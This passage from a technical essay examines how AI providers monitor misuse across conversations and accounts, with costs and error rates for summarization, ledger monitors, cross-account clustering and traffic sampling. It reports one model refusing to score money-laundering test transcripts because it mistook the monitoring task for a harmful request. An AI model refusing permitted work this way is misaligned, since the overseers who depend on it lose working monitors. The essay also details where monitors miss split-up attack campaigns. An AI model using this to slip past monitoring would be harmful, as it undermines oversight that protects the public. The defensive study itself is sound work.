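The problem is greatest for companies that build products on a provider's model and send all their customers' requests through one account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an optional field where these companies can enter a safety identifier for each end user. OpenAI can then keep a separate history for each person and act against them without cutting off the whole product. The identifier's value depends on how well the company knows its own users.

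A longer history strengthens the evidence that an account is unusual, but it doesn't help distinguish misusers from professionals whose ordinary work looks suspicious. The likelihood ratio compares a misuser with an average user, which a toxicologist or a security tester is not. Suppose 1 account in 1,000 belongs to someone whose work triggers flags at the same 15% rate as misuse. There would then be 10,000 such accounts and 100 misusers, and CUSUM would eventually raise an alarm on nearly all of these accounts. At most about 1% of those alarms could be for actual misuse.

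A provider therefore needs information from outside the score. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in a field where people use the same skills for attack and defence. It offers separate access programmes to verified researchers and security staff. If a provider had verified that a user was a toxicologist, it could compare that user's traffic with that of other toxicologists.

### Hierarchical summarization

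Adding up scores cannot detect some misuse, because no single event in it is even slightly suspicious. A user who asks an AI agent to click a button on a website might be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The pattern of use distinguishes the two. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* how Anthropic monitors for such patterns when its Claude models operate a computer.

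The method first uses a language model to summarize each interaction, meaning one prompt and the resulting output. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. Its summary is a few hundred tokens long and has fixed parts, including the user's intent and any real-world effects. A language model then reads the summaries together, usually hundreds from a single user, and writes a report on how that person is using the system. The report describes the types of use, assesses possible harms and cites representative interactions.

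The summarizing model also assigns a level of harm, which determines what goes to human reviewers. A reviewer reads the report first. If it suggests a violation, the reviewer checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample matters because the cited interactions are only those the model found suspicious.

Anthropic gives the model a description of known harms but also tells it to flag anything else clearly harmful. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the description hadn't specifically covered. Outside of activity by known testers, the worst behaviour Sumers and colleagues found was limited advertising spam on online marketplaces. They report that the method works well on real use, but give no recall figure for campaigns.

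The method saves more compute when interactions are longer. Reducing 100,000 tokens to 300 means the second stage reads over 300 times less text. The reference provider's exchanges average only 1,000 tokens, so summarizing each one would shorten a month's history from 300,000 tokens to 90,000. One summary per conversation would shorten it to 9,000 but keep less detail on each exchange. Either way, the first stage must still read all the original text once.

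### Details that matter only later

Anthropic staff compared a sample of the interaction summaries with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. These results are good for single interactions, but if failures were independent, a 2% failure rate would leave at least one incomplete summary in about a third of campaigns with 20 fragments.

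The larger difficulty is that nobody can know when writing a summary which details will matter later. Suppose a user asks for help with a friendly letter to the residents of an apartment building and mentions that most are over 80 and live alone. A good summary might read "wrote a letter to neighbours". A week later, the same user asks how banks check the identity of people who phone them, which is summarized as "general question about bank security". In a third session, the user asks for a telephone script about a refund.

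Each summary is accurate, and a rater comparing it with the conversation it covers would probably call it complete. But a judge reading all three would find nothing that connects them. The first summary left out the residents' age, which would have suggested fraud, because it was irrelevant to a letter. The judge could go back to the original conversation if the provider still has it, but would see no reason to from the summaries alone.

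Rewriting one summary after every session can lose even more detail, because each detail has to survive every later update while newer material competes for the same 1,000 tokens. If a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each update, it has only a 36% chance of surviving 20. Keeping separate session summaries avoids this repeated loss but takes more space and more reading.

A policy change causes a similar loss. If the provider starts looking for a new kind of fraud, it can run a new monitor over old text, but old summaries contain only what seemed important under the old policy.

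### Separating the record from the verdict

One way to preserve such details is to separate recording facts from judging whether they are suspicious. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses two model calls to do this. The first reads the whole history and lists relevant facts in neutral terms in a "ledger". The second reads only the ledger and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

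The researchers tested this on simulated AI agents that make bank transfers. Some agents broke the rules, for example by paying the wrong person or splitting a forbidden payment into several smaller ones. Each harmful transcript had a harmless counterpart, and the researchers lengthened both with irrelevant email and file searches. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged transcripts of over 50,000 tokens directly, it gave harmful and harmless ones nearly the same average score. With the ledger, the averages differed by more than 1.5 points for most types of violation.

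The comparison favours the ledger somewhat. Yang and colleagues wrote a separate extraction prompt for each of the four types of violation, so the prompt for the first call specified which facts to collect. The monitor without a ledger had only a general instruction to look for suspicious behaviour. A provider that keeps records for months doesn't know in advance which harm it will be looking for, and a ledger broad enough for every harm would be much longer.

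The results for split payments are the most relevant to decomposition. Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused to judge these transcripts, including every one under 40,000 tokens, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help with money laundering. Neutral wording stopped the refusals, but it sometimes made the payments look so ordinary that the second call gave them a low score. Yang and colleagues conclude that a record can be too neutral to be useful.

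Sun and colleagues cite this work for separating state tracking from judgment, and they include a similar design among their defences. A small model reduces each request to an operation, the objects involved and the effect, without deciding whether the request is safe. A judge then searches these records for steps that complement one another. Their attackers used accounts that the provider couldn't link, so the tests don't show how well such records would work on one account's history.

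A monitor could also store quotations instead of paraphrases. Pramod and colleagues use a two-call monitor that extracts quotations and then scores them. They adapted it from work by Arike and colleagues, who found that monitors often do better when shown less. A quotation keeps the user's exact words, including details whose importance nobody has noticed. However, the model still has to choose which passages to quote, and it would probably leave out the letter to elderly neighbours.

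### Wider context for higher-risk accounts

OpenAI already uses written memory across conversations, though only for suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious concern. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

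In internal tests with several conversations, the notes and related training improved safe responses by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so it's unclear how many dangerous cases remain. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a note can affect every later conversation in which the system uses that note.

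These notes go to the model that answers the user, so they help it respond more carefully but don't necessarily raise an alarm. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, describes a safeguard called "safety context" that combines safety signals from different conversations. This safeguard appears to be the same mechanism or a closely related one. OpenAI tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence.

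Astra is also the first model that OpenAI rates as having critical cyberattack capabilities, so the company has extended its monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists better handling of "cross conversation context" among its safeguard improvements. For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI has widened the context its monitors use and made the model refuse most dual-use cybersecurity requests that it would normally allow. OpenAI gives no figures for how far back the wider context reaches, how many accounts it covers or how many more campaigns it catches.

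Reserving the wider context for a few accounts keeps the compute overhead low. If the reference provider treated 10,000 accounts, or 1 in 1,000, as higher risk, its 4-billion-parameter monitor could reread their last 30 days at every request with 1.2% overhead. A judge as large as the served model could read the same histories once a day with 3% overhead. Accuracy would still drop on long histories, so the judge might do better with summaries and selected originals.

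As in a cascade, the system uses a record that takes little compute to choose which accounts get a more compute-intensive reading. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. It may then add monitoring, block more answers, ask the user to apply for trusted access, or suspend the account. It looks for repeated attempts and gradual escalation towards harm, which a list of flags can reveal.

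### Limits on what a provider can keep

A monitor can only use history that the provider still retains. If the provider deletes everything after 30 days, it never stores more than about seven fragments of a campaign that spreads 20 evenly over 90 days. OpenAI says it keeps safety summaries only "for a limited time" but doesn't specify how long.

A provider might delete the conversations and keep the scores or summaries for longer. That preserves some warning of slow misuse campaigns but weakens the evidence. A reviewer who sees a high score without the conversations that produced it can't tell a misuser from a toxicologist, and the account's owner can't effectively contest the score.

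Compressed records are still sensitive. Anthropic applies the same access controls to its summaries as to the original conversations. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers information about any identifiable person, including a risk score or summary attached to an account. The regulation requires companies to have a specific purpose for personal data, collect only what that purpose requires, and delete the data when it is no longer needed. Preventing misuse can be a valid purpose, but it is harder to justify keeping every user's full history for years in case it proves useful.

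The regulation also gives people the right to have their data erased, with exceptions, and restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. A provider that bans accounts on a CUSUM score alone may therefore have to offer human review, which adds to the reviewers' workload. These rules favour short, specific records with a fixed expiry date, such as a list of flags that keeps the text of flagged exchanges and deletes the rest.

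Some business customers have agreements under which the provider doesn't retain their prompts and answers. The provider can still check each request as it arrives, including any earlier conversation the customer's software sends with it, but once the request is over, there is no text left to summarize, embed or review. Whether the provider may keep just a score depends on the agreement.

The system that checks whether Astra itself takes unauthorized actions illustrates the effect. OpenAI says it can't always explain in detail why the system stopped a conversation, because the system respects the company's zero-retention commitments. Some API requests also arrive without a lasting conversation identifier. The system still checks these requests and can send an alert, but it can't join them into one sequence or pause the conversation automatically.

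## Linking related requests across accounts

One account's history is little help when a person sends each fragment of a task from a different account. To detect this misuse, the provider must identify which requests are related. It can compare the content of the requests or look for accounts that share payment details, network addresses or hours of activity.

Comparing many users' queries with one another began as a defence for image classifiers. Someone trying to fool or copy a classifier often sends it thousands of related images and studies the answers. In 2018, the PRADA system flagged series of queries whose distances from one another differed from those in ordinary traffic. Two years later, Chen, Carlini and Wagner compared each new image with a sliding window of earlier ones, which exposes an attacker who keeps sending slightly altered copies. Brown and colleagues survey this work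 in their 2025 benchmark and note that even a later version with adaptive thresholds failed against attackers who adapted to it.

Fragments of a decomposed task can differ in both wording and subject, so they are harder to match than altered copies of an image. A provider therefore needs both a fast search and a similarity measure that places fragments of the same campaign close together.

### What it costs to search earlier requests

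The usual way to compare two texts is through their embeddings. If each embedding is a list of d numbers, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the similarity of a new request e and a stored request x is:

similarity = e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + … + e_d x_d

Identical lists have a similarity of 1, and unrelated texts usually score much lower. Each comparison takes about d multiplications and d additions. Comparing a new request with all N stored ones therefore takes work proportional to d × N, written O(dN).

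The reference provider's embeddings have 1,024 numbers, and a day's history is 100 million requests. Searching all of it takes about 205 billion operations per new request, or 0.1% of the 200 trillion needed to serve the exchange. Computing the embedding with a 300-million-parameter model takes three times as many operations as the search. With 30 days of history, the search takes about 6 trillion operations, or 3% of the compute needed to serve the exchange.

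Memory is the tighter limit. At two bytes per number, a day of embeddings takes up 205 gigabytes and 30 days take up 6.1 terabytes, which requires 77 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Each search must read all the stored embeddings, although one pass can serve a batch of requests. A chip that reads 2 terabytes per second takes 40 milliseconds to read 80 gigabytes.

The provider can instead group similar requests into M clusters and compare a new request only with each cluster's centre, the average of the embeddings in it. This takes O(dM) work. With a million clusters, that is about 2 billion operations, a hundredth of the work of searching all of one day's requests. The centres fit in 2 gigabytes. This method finds the most similar cluster, which doesn't always contain the most similar single request.

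### Approximate indexes

An approximate nearest-neighbour index compares a new item with only a small share of the stored items and still finds most of the closest ones. The three common designs save work in different ways, so they miss neighbours for different reasons.

A partitioned index divides the stored embeddings into cells and searches only the cells nearest to the new request. If a day's history is split into 10,000 cells of 10,000 requests each, searching the nearest 20 cells takes 210,000 comparisons, including 10,000 with the cell centres. The search misses any neighbour in a skipped cell, even one just across the border from a cell it searched.

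A graph-based index links each stored request to a few dozen similar ones. To find matches for a new request, the search starts at one stored request, moves repeatedly to the linked request closest to the new one, and stops when no linked request is closer. It typically needs only thousands of comparisons but can stop before reaching the most similar requests. If each request has 32 links of four bytes, the links add 128 bytes to its 2,048-byte embedding. Deleting a request is awkward because other searches may depend on paths through it, which is a drawback for a provider that must erase text after 30 days.

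A hashed index gives each embedding a short code, designed so that similar embeddings often get the same code, and compares only requests whose codes match. One way to make the code is to draw random planes through the space of embeddings and record which side of each plane an embedding is on. Two embeddings separated by an angle of θ degrees fall on the same side of a random plane with this probability:

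P(same side) = 1 − θ/180

Two embeddings 30 degrees apart have a 5% chance of falling on the same side of all 16 planes. The index therefore keeps several tables, each with its own planes. With 50 tables, the chance that the codes match in at least one rises to 94%. Blacklight, one of the image defences, uses similar hashing.

| Index over 100 million requests | Comparisons per search | Extra memory per request | Why it misses a neighbour |
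|---|---|---|---|
| None (full search) | 100 million | None | It doesn't |
| Partitioned | 210,000 | About 4 bytes | The neighbour is in a cell the search skipped |
| Graph-based | Thousands | 128 bytes | The search stops in the wrong area |
| Hashed, 50 tables | About 76,000 | About 200 bytes | The codes differ in every table |

A provider can also compress the embeddings. At 64 bytes each, 30 days of embeddings would fit in 192 gigabytes, but the search would rank close candidates less accurately.

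Missed neighbours matter less when detecting campaigns than in single lookups, because a later fragment may have several earlier ones to match. If an index finds each true neighbour 90% of the time and the misses are independent, a search for a fragment with three true neighbours will miss all of them only once in a thousand times. The larger risk is that the fragments are not close enough to be neighbours at all.

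### Periodic clustering with Clio

The simplest way to use clusters is to collect conversations for a while and then group them all at once. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system Anthropic uses to do this. A language model first summarizes an aspect of each conversation, such as its topic or what the user asked for. Clio then computes an embedding of each summary and groups the embeddings with k-means. K-means assigns each embedding to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats. Another model names the clusters and arranges them in a hierarchy for staff to browse.

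Clio has exposed misuse that no single conversation revealed. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords about the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. In another case, many accounts sought sexually explicit role-play using prompts with the same complex structure. Several of the attempts Clio found used formats that a search for matching text would have missed.

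Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, including $45 to summarize the individual conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might leak from Clio, explains that this step typically uses a small model because it runs once for every chat. The estimate assumes conversations of 1,000 tokens. The reference provider's conversations are ten times as long, and summarizing all 10 million each day would cost about $27,000 a day at the same 2024 prices, or about $10 million a year.

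The clustering itself takes very little compute by comparison. Running 100 passes of k-means over those 10 million conversations, with 100,000 clusters, takes about as many operations as serving 1,000 exchanges. A provider that already summarizes its traffic could therefore add clustering with little extra compute.

Clio is poorly suited to finding small campaigns. Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for identifying rare behaviour, because it is designed to find patterns that many conversations share. Their cost estimate assumes about 100 conversations per cluster, so a campaign spread over 20 conversations would make up at most about a fifth of a cluster, even if Clio grouped them all together. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio identified the correct broad category 94% of the time, but this measures how well it sorts topics. The study doesn't report recall for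 coordinated misuse.

A daily run also reviews requests after the fact, so a campaign can finish before anyone sees the cluster. Anthropic doesn't act automatically on clusters alone, since harmless users can end up in a suspicious one. To protect privacy, Clio ordinarily discards clusters with too few accounts. In safety investigations it keeps them, and a small number of authorized staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

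### Clustering live traffic

To stop an answer in time, a provider has to link each request to related ones as it arrives. Re-clustering all stored requests each time would take O(dN²) work if every pair were compared. With one day of history at the reference provider, that is about 100,000 times the compute needed to serve the exchange. The 2026 distributed-attack study by Brown and colleagues avoids this by keeping a set of clusters and updating only those relevant to the new request.

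The monitor in that study keeps suspicious material in a buffer, an approach Brown and colleagues had tested on single accounts in their 2025 benchmark. Their monitor stored up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts from separate conversations, and a judge read them together. A stronger judge evidently gained more from this. The AUC of Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.71 to 0.86, while that of a specially trained Llama Guard 3 rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

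That design depends on a stable account, and it called the judge at every request. If each stored prompt were 700 tokens long, a 70-billion-parameter judge would read 21,000 tokens per exchange, and the reference provider's overhead would be about 1,470%. The 2026 monitor stores evidence by cluster instead of by account and calls its judge only occasionally. It handles each request as follows:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request with its context and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
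2. A small model computes an embedding of the same text.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centre of every cluster. If the nearest one is similar enough, the request joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly. Otherwise, it starts a new cluster.
4. The cluster's buffer stores the text and its score, removes duplicates and ranks the entries by suspicion.
5. The system calls a judge if the request's own score is high but too low for an outright refusal, or if the cluster has gathered enough evidence from other sessions. For the second condition, the k highest scores must add up to more than a threshold, and at least k earlier entries must each reach a minimum score.
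6. The judge reads a summary of the cluster and its most suspicious entries, then allows or refuses the current request.

The judge is instructed to treat related steps in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session. Several moderate scores can therefore lead to a refusal even if none would justify one alone. But the first monitor must still score the fragments as at least mildly suspicious, because entries with very low scores never reach the judge.

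The cost of each request is:

cost = first score + O(dM + M log M) + q × C

Here M log M is the work of sorting the clusters by similarity, C is the cost of the judge, and q is 1 if the system calls the judge and 0 if it doesn't. Brown and colleagues report little added delay for about 99% of requests. The remaining 1% can still be expensive because the judge reads several people's requests at once. If the judge read 20 entries of 1,000 tokens each for 1% of exchanges, it would add 0.8% to the reference provider's serving cost if it had 4 billion parameters, and 20% if it were as large as the served model.

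### Results of the live monitor

The researchers hid 50 distributed hacking tasks in harmless traffic from coding agents and web assistants, and repeated the test five times with new harmless samples. They compared the monitor with one that scores each context separately, using GPT-4.1 mini for both. Refusing one harmful request again counts as catching the campaign. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations with a refusal.

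| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single-context | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Single-context | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single-context | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The cross-account monitor thus caught more campaigns at the same false positive rate, or the same number with about half the false positives. It also caught them after fewer harmful steps. Counting undetected campaigns at their full length, the 99th percentile of harmful steps before detection was 25.4 at its 4.30% setting, compared with 37.2 for a single-context monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. An attacker who completes 25 harmful steps may still have caused serious damage.

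Brown and colleagues say the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. These figures don't show that, since the lead is 6 to 12 percentage points with 10 harmless conversations per harmful one and about 11 points with 100. Narrowing is still plausible. Suppose the judge reads only a cluster's 20 most suspicious entries, and 1% of harmless exchanges score higher than a typical fragment. In a cluster with 1,000 harmless exchanges, about 10 would rank above the fragment, so the judge would still read it, but with 10,000, about 100 would rank above it and it would fall outside the top 20.

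At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would wrongly refuse requests in about 147,000 of the reference provider's 10 million daily conversations. If recall stayed at 65.8%, it would catch about 66 of the day's 100 campaigns and wrongly interrupt more than 2,200 conversations for each one caught. This estimate is optimistic because harmful conversations are at least fifty times rarer at the reference provider than in the harder test. A provider could instead examine flagged conversations more closely, but 147,000 reviews a day would be far too many for the number of reviewers considered earlier.

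Six testers with full access to the monitor attacked it for two months and found two weaknesses. It could split related activity between clusters, which delayed review, and it kept ambiguous examples too long, which caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems. They also found that the monitor caught repeated jailbreak attempts, because attackers reuse variants across accounts.

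### Training embeddings to recognise a shared goal

Ordinary embeddings group texts by subject, which helps only if the fragments of a campaign share a subject. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains an embedding model to group fragments by the goal they serve. Its dataset has about 3.6 million requests, including fragments of 8,681 harmful goals. Training pulls fragments of the same harmful goal together and pushes harmless requests away from them. It doesn't pull harmless requests towards one another, because that would group requests from people who are doing unrelated things.

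The training data also includes the original, undivided goal. Two fragments may have almost nothing in common, but each is somewhat related to the whole task, so both can move towards it. Performance fell substantially without the original goals, and it was also far worse when the researchers replaced the trained model with a larger, ordinary embedding model. For fragments like these, a better search index would help little without a better measure of similarity.

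TwinGate compares each new request with all stored requests, regardless of account. It first uses an ordinary embedding to check for a near-duplicate. If it finds one, it repeats its decision on that request, which prevents common harmless questions from looking like coordinated activity. Otherwise, it compares the requests using a specially trained embedding and blocks the new one if any stored request is similar enough. The first fragment of a new campaign normally gets through because no stored request matches it.

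TwinGate blocked at least one fragment for more than 76% of harmful goals that weren't in its training data, with a false positive rate below 0.2% per request. In a stricter test with one set of fragments per goal, recall was 77% and the first block came at position 2.65 on average. An attacker in a caught campaign would therefore receive one or two answers, on average, before the first block. Requiring two matching earlier requests instead of one lowered recall to 73%, and requiring three lowered it to 51%.

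Attackers who could adapt gained little. An automated attack that almost always succeeded without a defence succeeded about 9% of the time against TwinGate, and at most 18% when the attacker knew the model's exact parameters. Failed attempts stay in TwinGate's memory and make later ones easier to match, so persistence didn't help.

TwinGate needs little compute because its two embedding models have only about 400 million parameters each. Running both on a typical 700-token user message would add about 0.6% to the reference provider's serving cost. A four-chip server handled over 1,700 requests per second, more than the reference provider's average of about 1,160, with a 99th-percentile delay below 300 milliseconds. TwinGate reads only the request, so it can run during prefill.

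Storage takes more hardware. Each of the two sets of embeddings has its own 40-gigabyte chip, which holds up to 6 million requests. The delay barely changed up to that size, but jumped to over 840 milliseconds at 7 million requests, when the memory ran out. One day's history at the reference provider would need 34 such chips. For larger collections, Sun and colleagues suggest Faiss and Milvus, two systems for searching embeddings.

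The false positive rate is the main doubt about using TwinGate at this scale. A rate of 0.2% would block up to 200,000 harmless requests a day, so at most about 1% of blocks could be stopping actual misuse. The rate might also rise as the store grows, because a single similar request is enough to trigger a block. The test stream was about a tenth of the dataset, or roughly 360,000 requests. If each stored request added an equal and independent chance of a false match, a rate of 0.2% with that many stored requests would rise to over 40% with 100 million. In practice, matches overlap heavily and the check for near-duplicates would catch many of them, so the increase should be much smaller. A provider would still have to set a stricter threshold and accept lower recall.

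The test goals also came from the same four public collections as the training goals, and one attack framework produced all the harmful fragments. Leaving out one of the three language models that split the goals into fragments reduced performance only slightly, so TwinGate doesn't just recognise one model's style. That result is weaker evidence of how TwinGate would handle kinds of goals missing from the collections.

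### Payment, network and timing

Accounts can also be linked by information other than the content of their requests. Two accounts may share a payment card or network address, or take turns being active during the same hours. Finding an exact match takes one database lookup, without running a model, and the provider can check once per session instead of once per request.

A detail shared by several accounts is stronger evidence that they are connected when strangers rarely share it. A payment card used by three accounts is strong evidence. A shared network address is weaker evidence because it may serve an entire university or a mobile operator's customers. Activity during the same evening hours is also weak evidence because millions of people are online then.

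Chance matches are a serious problem because there are so many pairs of accounts. The reference provider's 10 million active accounts form about 50 trillion pairs. If each of the 100 campaigns used 20 accounts, only 19,000 of those pairs would be related. If two unrelated accounts had a 1 in 100,000 chance of sharing a network address, about 500 million pairs would share one by chance. Even if each campaign ran all its accounts from a single address, so that every related pair matched, there would be about 26,000 chance matches for every related pair.

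Combining signals makes the evidence much stronger. If unrelated accounts also had a 1 in 100,000 chance of sending closely similar requests, only about 5,000 unrelated pairs would match on both signals by chance. If all the related pairs also matched on both, most of the matching pairs would be related. This assumes that the two signals are independent, but colleagues in one laboratory share both a network and a subject.

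Metadata is less useful when users reach the model through another company's product, because the payment details and network address may belong to that company. Free accounts may have no payment details.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says they used the answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Fortune (2026) reported these claims as allegations.

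The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. An ordinary account at the reference provider reaches that number in a little over two months, so total volume alone wouldn't necessarily make such an account stand out. As with decomposition, many of the exchanges could look acceptable alone. But 16 million exchanges give a provider far more to link than 20 fragments do, so the case is weak evidence that a provider could find a small campaign.

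A well-funded organisation may be able to obtain accounts in large numbers. In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues argue that rotating accounts makes an attack harder, because the attacker needs new payment or verification details each time and the switching may look unusual. They suggest that providers could use stronger identity or payment checks, perhaps building on the rules that require banks to verify customers. Such checks would make linking more reliable, but every harmless user would also lose some privacy and convenience.

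### False splits and false merges

Any method of linking can put one campaign's requests in separate groups (a false split) or unrelated people's requests in the same group (a false merge). Sun and colleagues explain in their study of unlinkable identities that a split can let an attack go undetected, while a merge can make harmless requests look harmful.

Suppose the system calls the judge when a cluster reaches five moderately suspicious requests, and a campaign includes ten such requests. If all ten land in one cluster, the fifth triggers the call, but if they are split among three clusters with at most four in each, the judge is never called.

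Merges produce the opposite error. If a cluster about network security receives 10,000 harmless exchanges and 0.1% of them look moderately suspicious, those ten are enough to trigger the same review, even though they come from people who have never met. The judge may recognise that the requests have no common purpose, but it has to decide from short excerpts of strangers' conversations.

A stricter similarity threshold produces more and smaller clusters, so it splits related requests more often and merges unrelated ones less often. The final version of Brown and colleagues' 2026 monitor compares each request with several related clusters, which makes a split less damaging but brings in more unrelated material. Linking accounts by metadata involves the same trade-off. Linking every account on a shared address groups everyone in an office together, while requiring the same payment card separates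 the accounts of a person who uses two cards.

If limited memory forces a monitoring system to discard the first fragment of a campaign before the second arrives, it can't link the two. TwinGate saves space by merging similar stored requests into one representative and keeping the representatives that new requests still match. Sun and colleagues tested this with the fragments spaced as far apart as possible. Performance held up when the store had room for only a quarter of the traffic, declined noticeably at 15% and fell sharply at 10%. Retention rules can still force a provider to delete stored requests sooner than memory limits would.

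Users who are wrongly refused because of a merge may complain, but nobody reports a campaign whose requests the system failed to link. A provider that adjusts its threshold mainly in response to complaints will therefore tend to cause more splits. Complaints about merges are also hard to resolve, because the evidence against one user consists partly of other people's private conversations.

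## Sampling traffic for review

A provider can have a person or a judge review a sample of traffic, including exchanges that no monitor flagged, to look for campaigns its monitors missed. This sample should focus on traffic where misuse is likely. A provider can also use a sample to estimate how common misuse is, but then it must know each exchange's chance of being sampled, and every exchange must have a chance above zero.

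The precision of an estimate of how common misuse is depends mainly on how many harmful cases the sample contains, so when traffic is very heavy, sampling a small share of it can be enough. Heavy traffic doesn't help catch campaigns in the same way, because a 1% sample always leaves out about 99% of the harmful exchanges.

### The chance of catching a campaign

Suppose the provider samples each exchange independently with probability s, and a reviewer recognises a lone fragment with probability d. The chance that a given fragment enters the sample and the reviewer recognises it is sd, so the provider misses it with probability 1 − sd. If these chances are independent, it misses all m fragments of a campaign with probability (1 − sd)^m. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

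P(caught) = 1 − (1 − sd)^m

With 20 fragments and a sampling rate of 1%, a reviewer who recognised every fragment would catch the campaign 18% of the time, and one who recognised 5% of fragments would catch it 1% of the time.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses the same formula for audits in which customers check parts of an AI company's computation. In one case, checking 10% of the relevant blocks detects tampering 90% of the time, which implies the tampering affects about 22 blocks. That calculation assumes checking an altered block always exposes it (d = 1), but d is much lower for lone fragments.

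A reviewer may need several fragments to recognise a campaign. Any particular set of j fragments is the exact set in the sample with probability s^j × (1 − s)^(m − j), and there are C(m, j) such sets. Adding up the cases with k or more fragments gives:

P(at least k fragments in the sample) = Σ C(m, j) × s^j × (1 − s)^(m − j), for j from k to m

At a 1% sampling rate, the chance of drawing exactly one of 20 fragments is 16.5%, exactly two 1.6%, and three or more only 0.1%. A reviewer who received three would still have to notice that they belong together. The chance of drawing three or more rises to 32% at a 10% sampling rate and to 50% at about 13%.

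At the reference provider, a 1% sample contains a million exchanges a day. A judge as large as the served model could read them with 1% overhead. The fifty human reviewers considered earlier can check 12,000 exchanges a day, so they would see a fragment from one of the 100 daily campaigns about once every four days.

Sampling works much better when misuse leaves thousands of traces. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) examines how much traffic an auditor must sample to include at least 1,000 malicious messages when someone smuggles a model's parameters out in its replies. It assumes a terabyte of text a day in messages of 2 kilobytes, or 500 million messages. If 1% of these, or 5 million, were malicious, sampling little more than 0.02% of the traffic would be enough. The reference provider has only 2,000 harmful fragments a day, from 100 unrelated campaigns.

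### Evidence from network security

Internet operators have a similar problem with port scans, in which one computer contacts many addresses or ports to see which respond. Each contact looks ordinary on its own, so operators have to identify the scanner from the pattern. Routers on busy links often sample individual packets, the small units of data that networks carry, because recording every packet would take too much memory and processing.

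*Impact of Packet Sampling on Portscan Detection* (Mai, Sridharan and colleagues, 2006) tested how well a detector designed for complete traffic works on samples. The samples came from an hour of traffic on a backbone link of the US operator Sprint, in which earlier researchers had identified 447 scanners by hand.

| Packets sampled | Scanners detected | False alarms per 100 true scanners |
|---|---|---|
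| All | 79.6% | 72 |
| 1 in 10 | 82.1% | 223 |
| 1 in 100 | 69.1% | 49 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30.4% | 4 |

Sampling one packet in ten tripled the false alarms. The detector counts a connection with a single opening packet as a failed attempt, which is typical of scanners. Sampling leaves only one visible packet from many ordinary connections, so they look like failed attempts too. The detector's scoring was based on a failed attempt being four times as likely from a scanner as from an ordinary computer. In the sampled traffic, the ratio was only about 1.03, so a failed attempt was almost no evidence of scanning. Detectors that also counted how many different addresses a computer contacted raised far fewer false alarms, because sampling doesn't bias that measure in the same way.

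A misuse monitor designed for whole conversations could have the same trouble with isolated exchanges. A question about how banks identify callers may look suspicious if the sample omits an earlier message in which the user says they train bank staff.

*Is Sampled Data Sufficient for Anomaly Detection?* (Mai, Chuah and colleagues, 2006) compared packet sampling with sampling whole flows, meaning all the packets of one connection. The complete traffic contained 21 surges. When the samples included 37% of flows, whole-flow sampling found all 21 surges and packet sampling found 19. At 8% of flows, whole-flow sampling found 18 and packet sampling found 6, and at 1.5%, they found 13 and 1. Whole-flow sampling also avoided the extra false alarms that packet sampling caused in scan detection.

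Two other methods favoured large flows in order to measure heavy users accurately. They detected at most two surges at the lower rates because the surges consisted mostly of small flows. A provider that sampled accounts in proportion to their traffic could similarly miss campaigns on accounts that send little traffic.

Whole-flow sampling was too resource-intensive for most routers because they would have had to assign every packet to a flow first. *Evaluating the Impact of Traffic Sampling on AATAC's DDoS Detection* raises the same objection. The problem matters less to an AI provider because the requests it receives normally include an account identifier.

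The network results suggest that sampling can weaken detection, but they don't predict its recall for misuse, because the traffic dates from 2003 and 2004 and a scanner may send far more packets than a campaign has fragments. The problem did affect more than one detector. *Characterizing and Improving Distributed Intrusion Detection Systems* found that the performance of Snort, a widely used intrusion detector, dropped considerably even with one packet in five.

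### Keeping related requests together

A provider can sample whole accounts instead of separate exchanges. Sampling 1% of accounts produces the same average workload, a million exchanges a day. A campaign that uses one account has a 1% chance of being sampled in full. That is ten times the chance of exchange sampling finding enough fragments when the reviewer needs three, but much lower than its 18% chance when one is enough. Both methods sample an average of 0.2 fragments per campaign, but account sampling concentrates them in fewer campaigns.

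The table shows how this changes when a campaign divides its 20 fragments equally among several accounts.

| Sampling method, at 1% | At least one fragment in the sample | At least three fragments in the sample |
|---|---|---|
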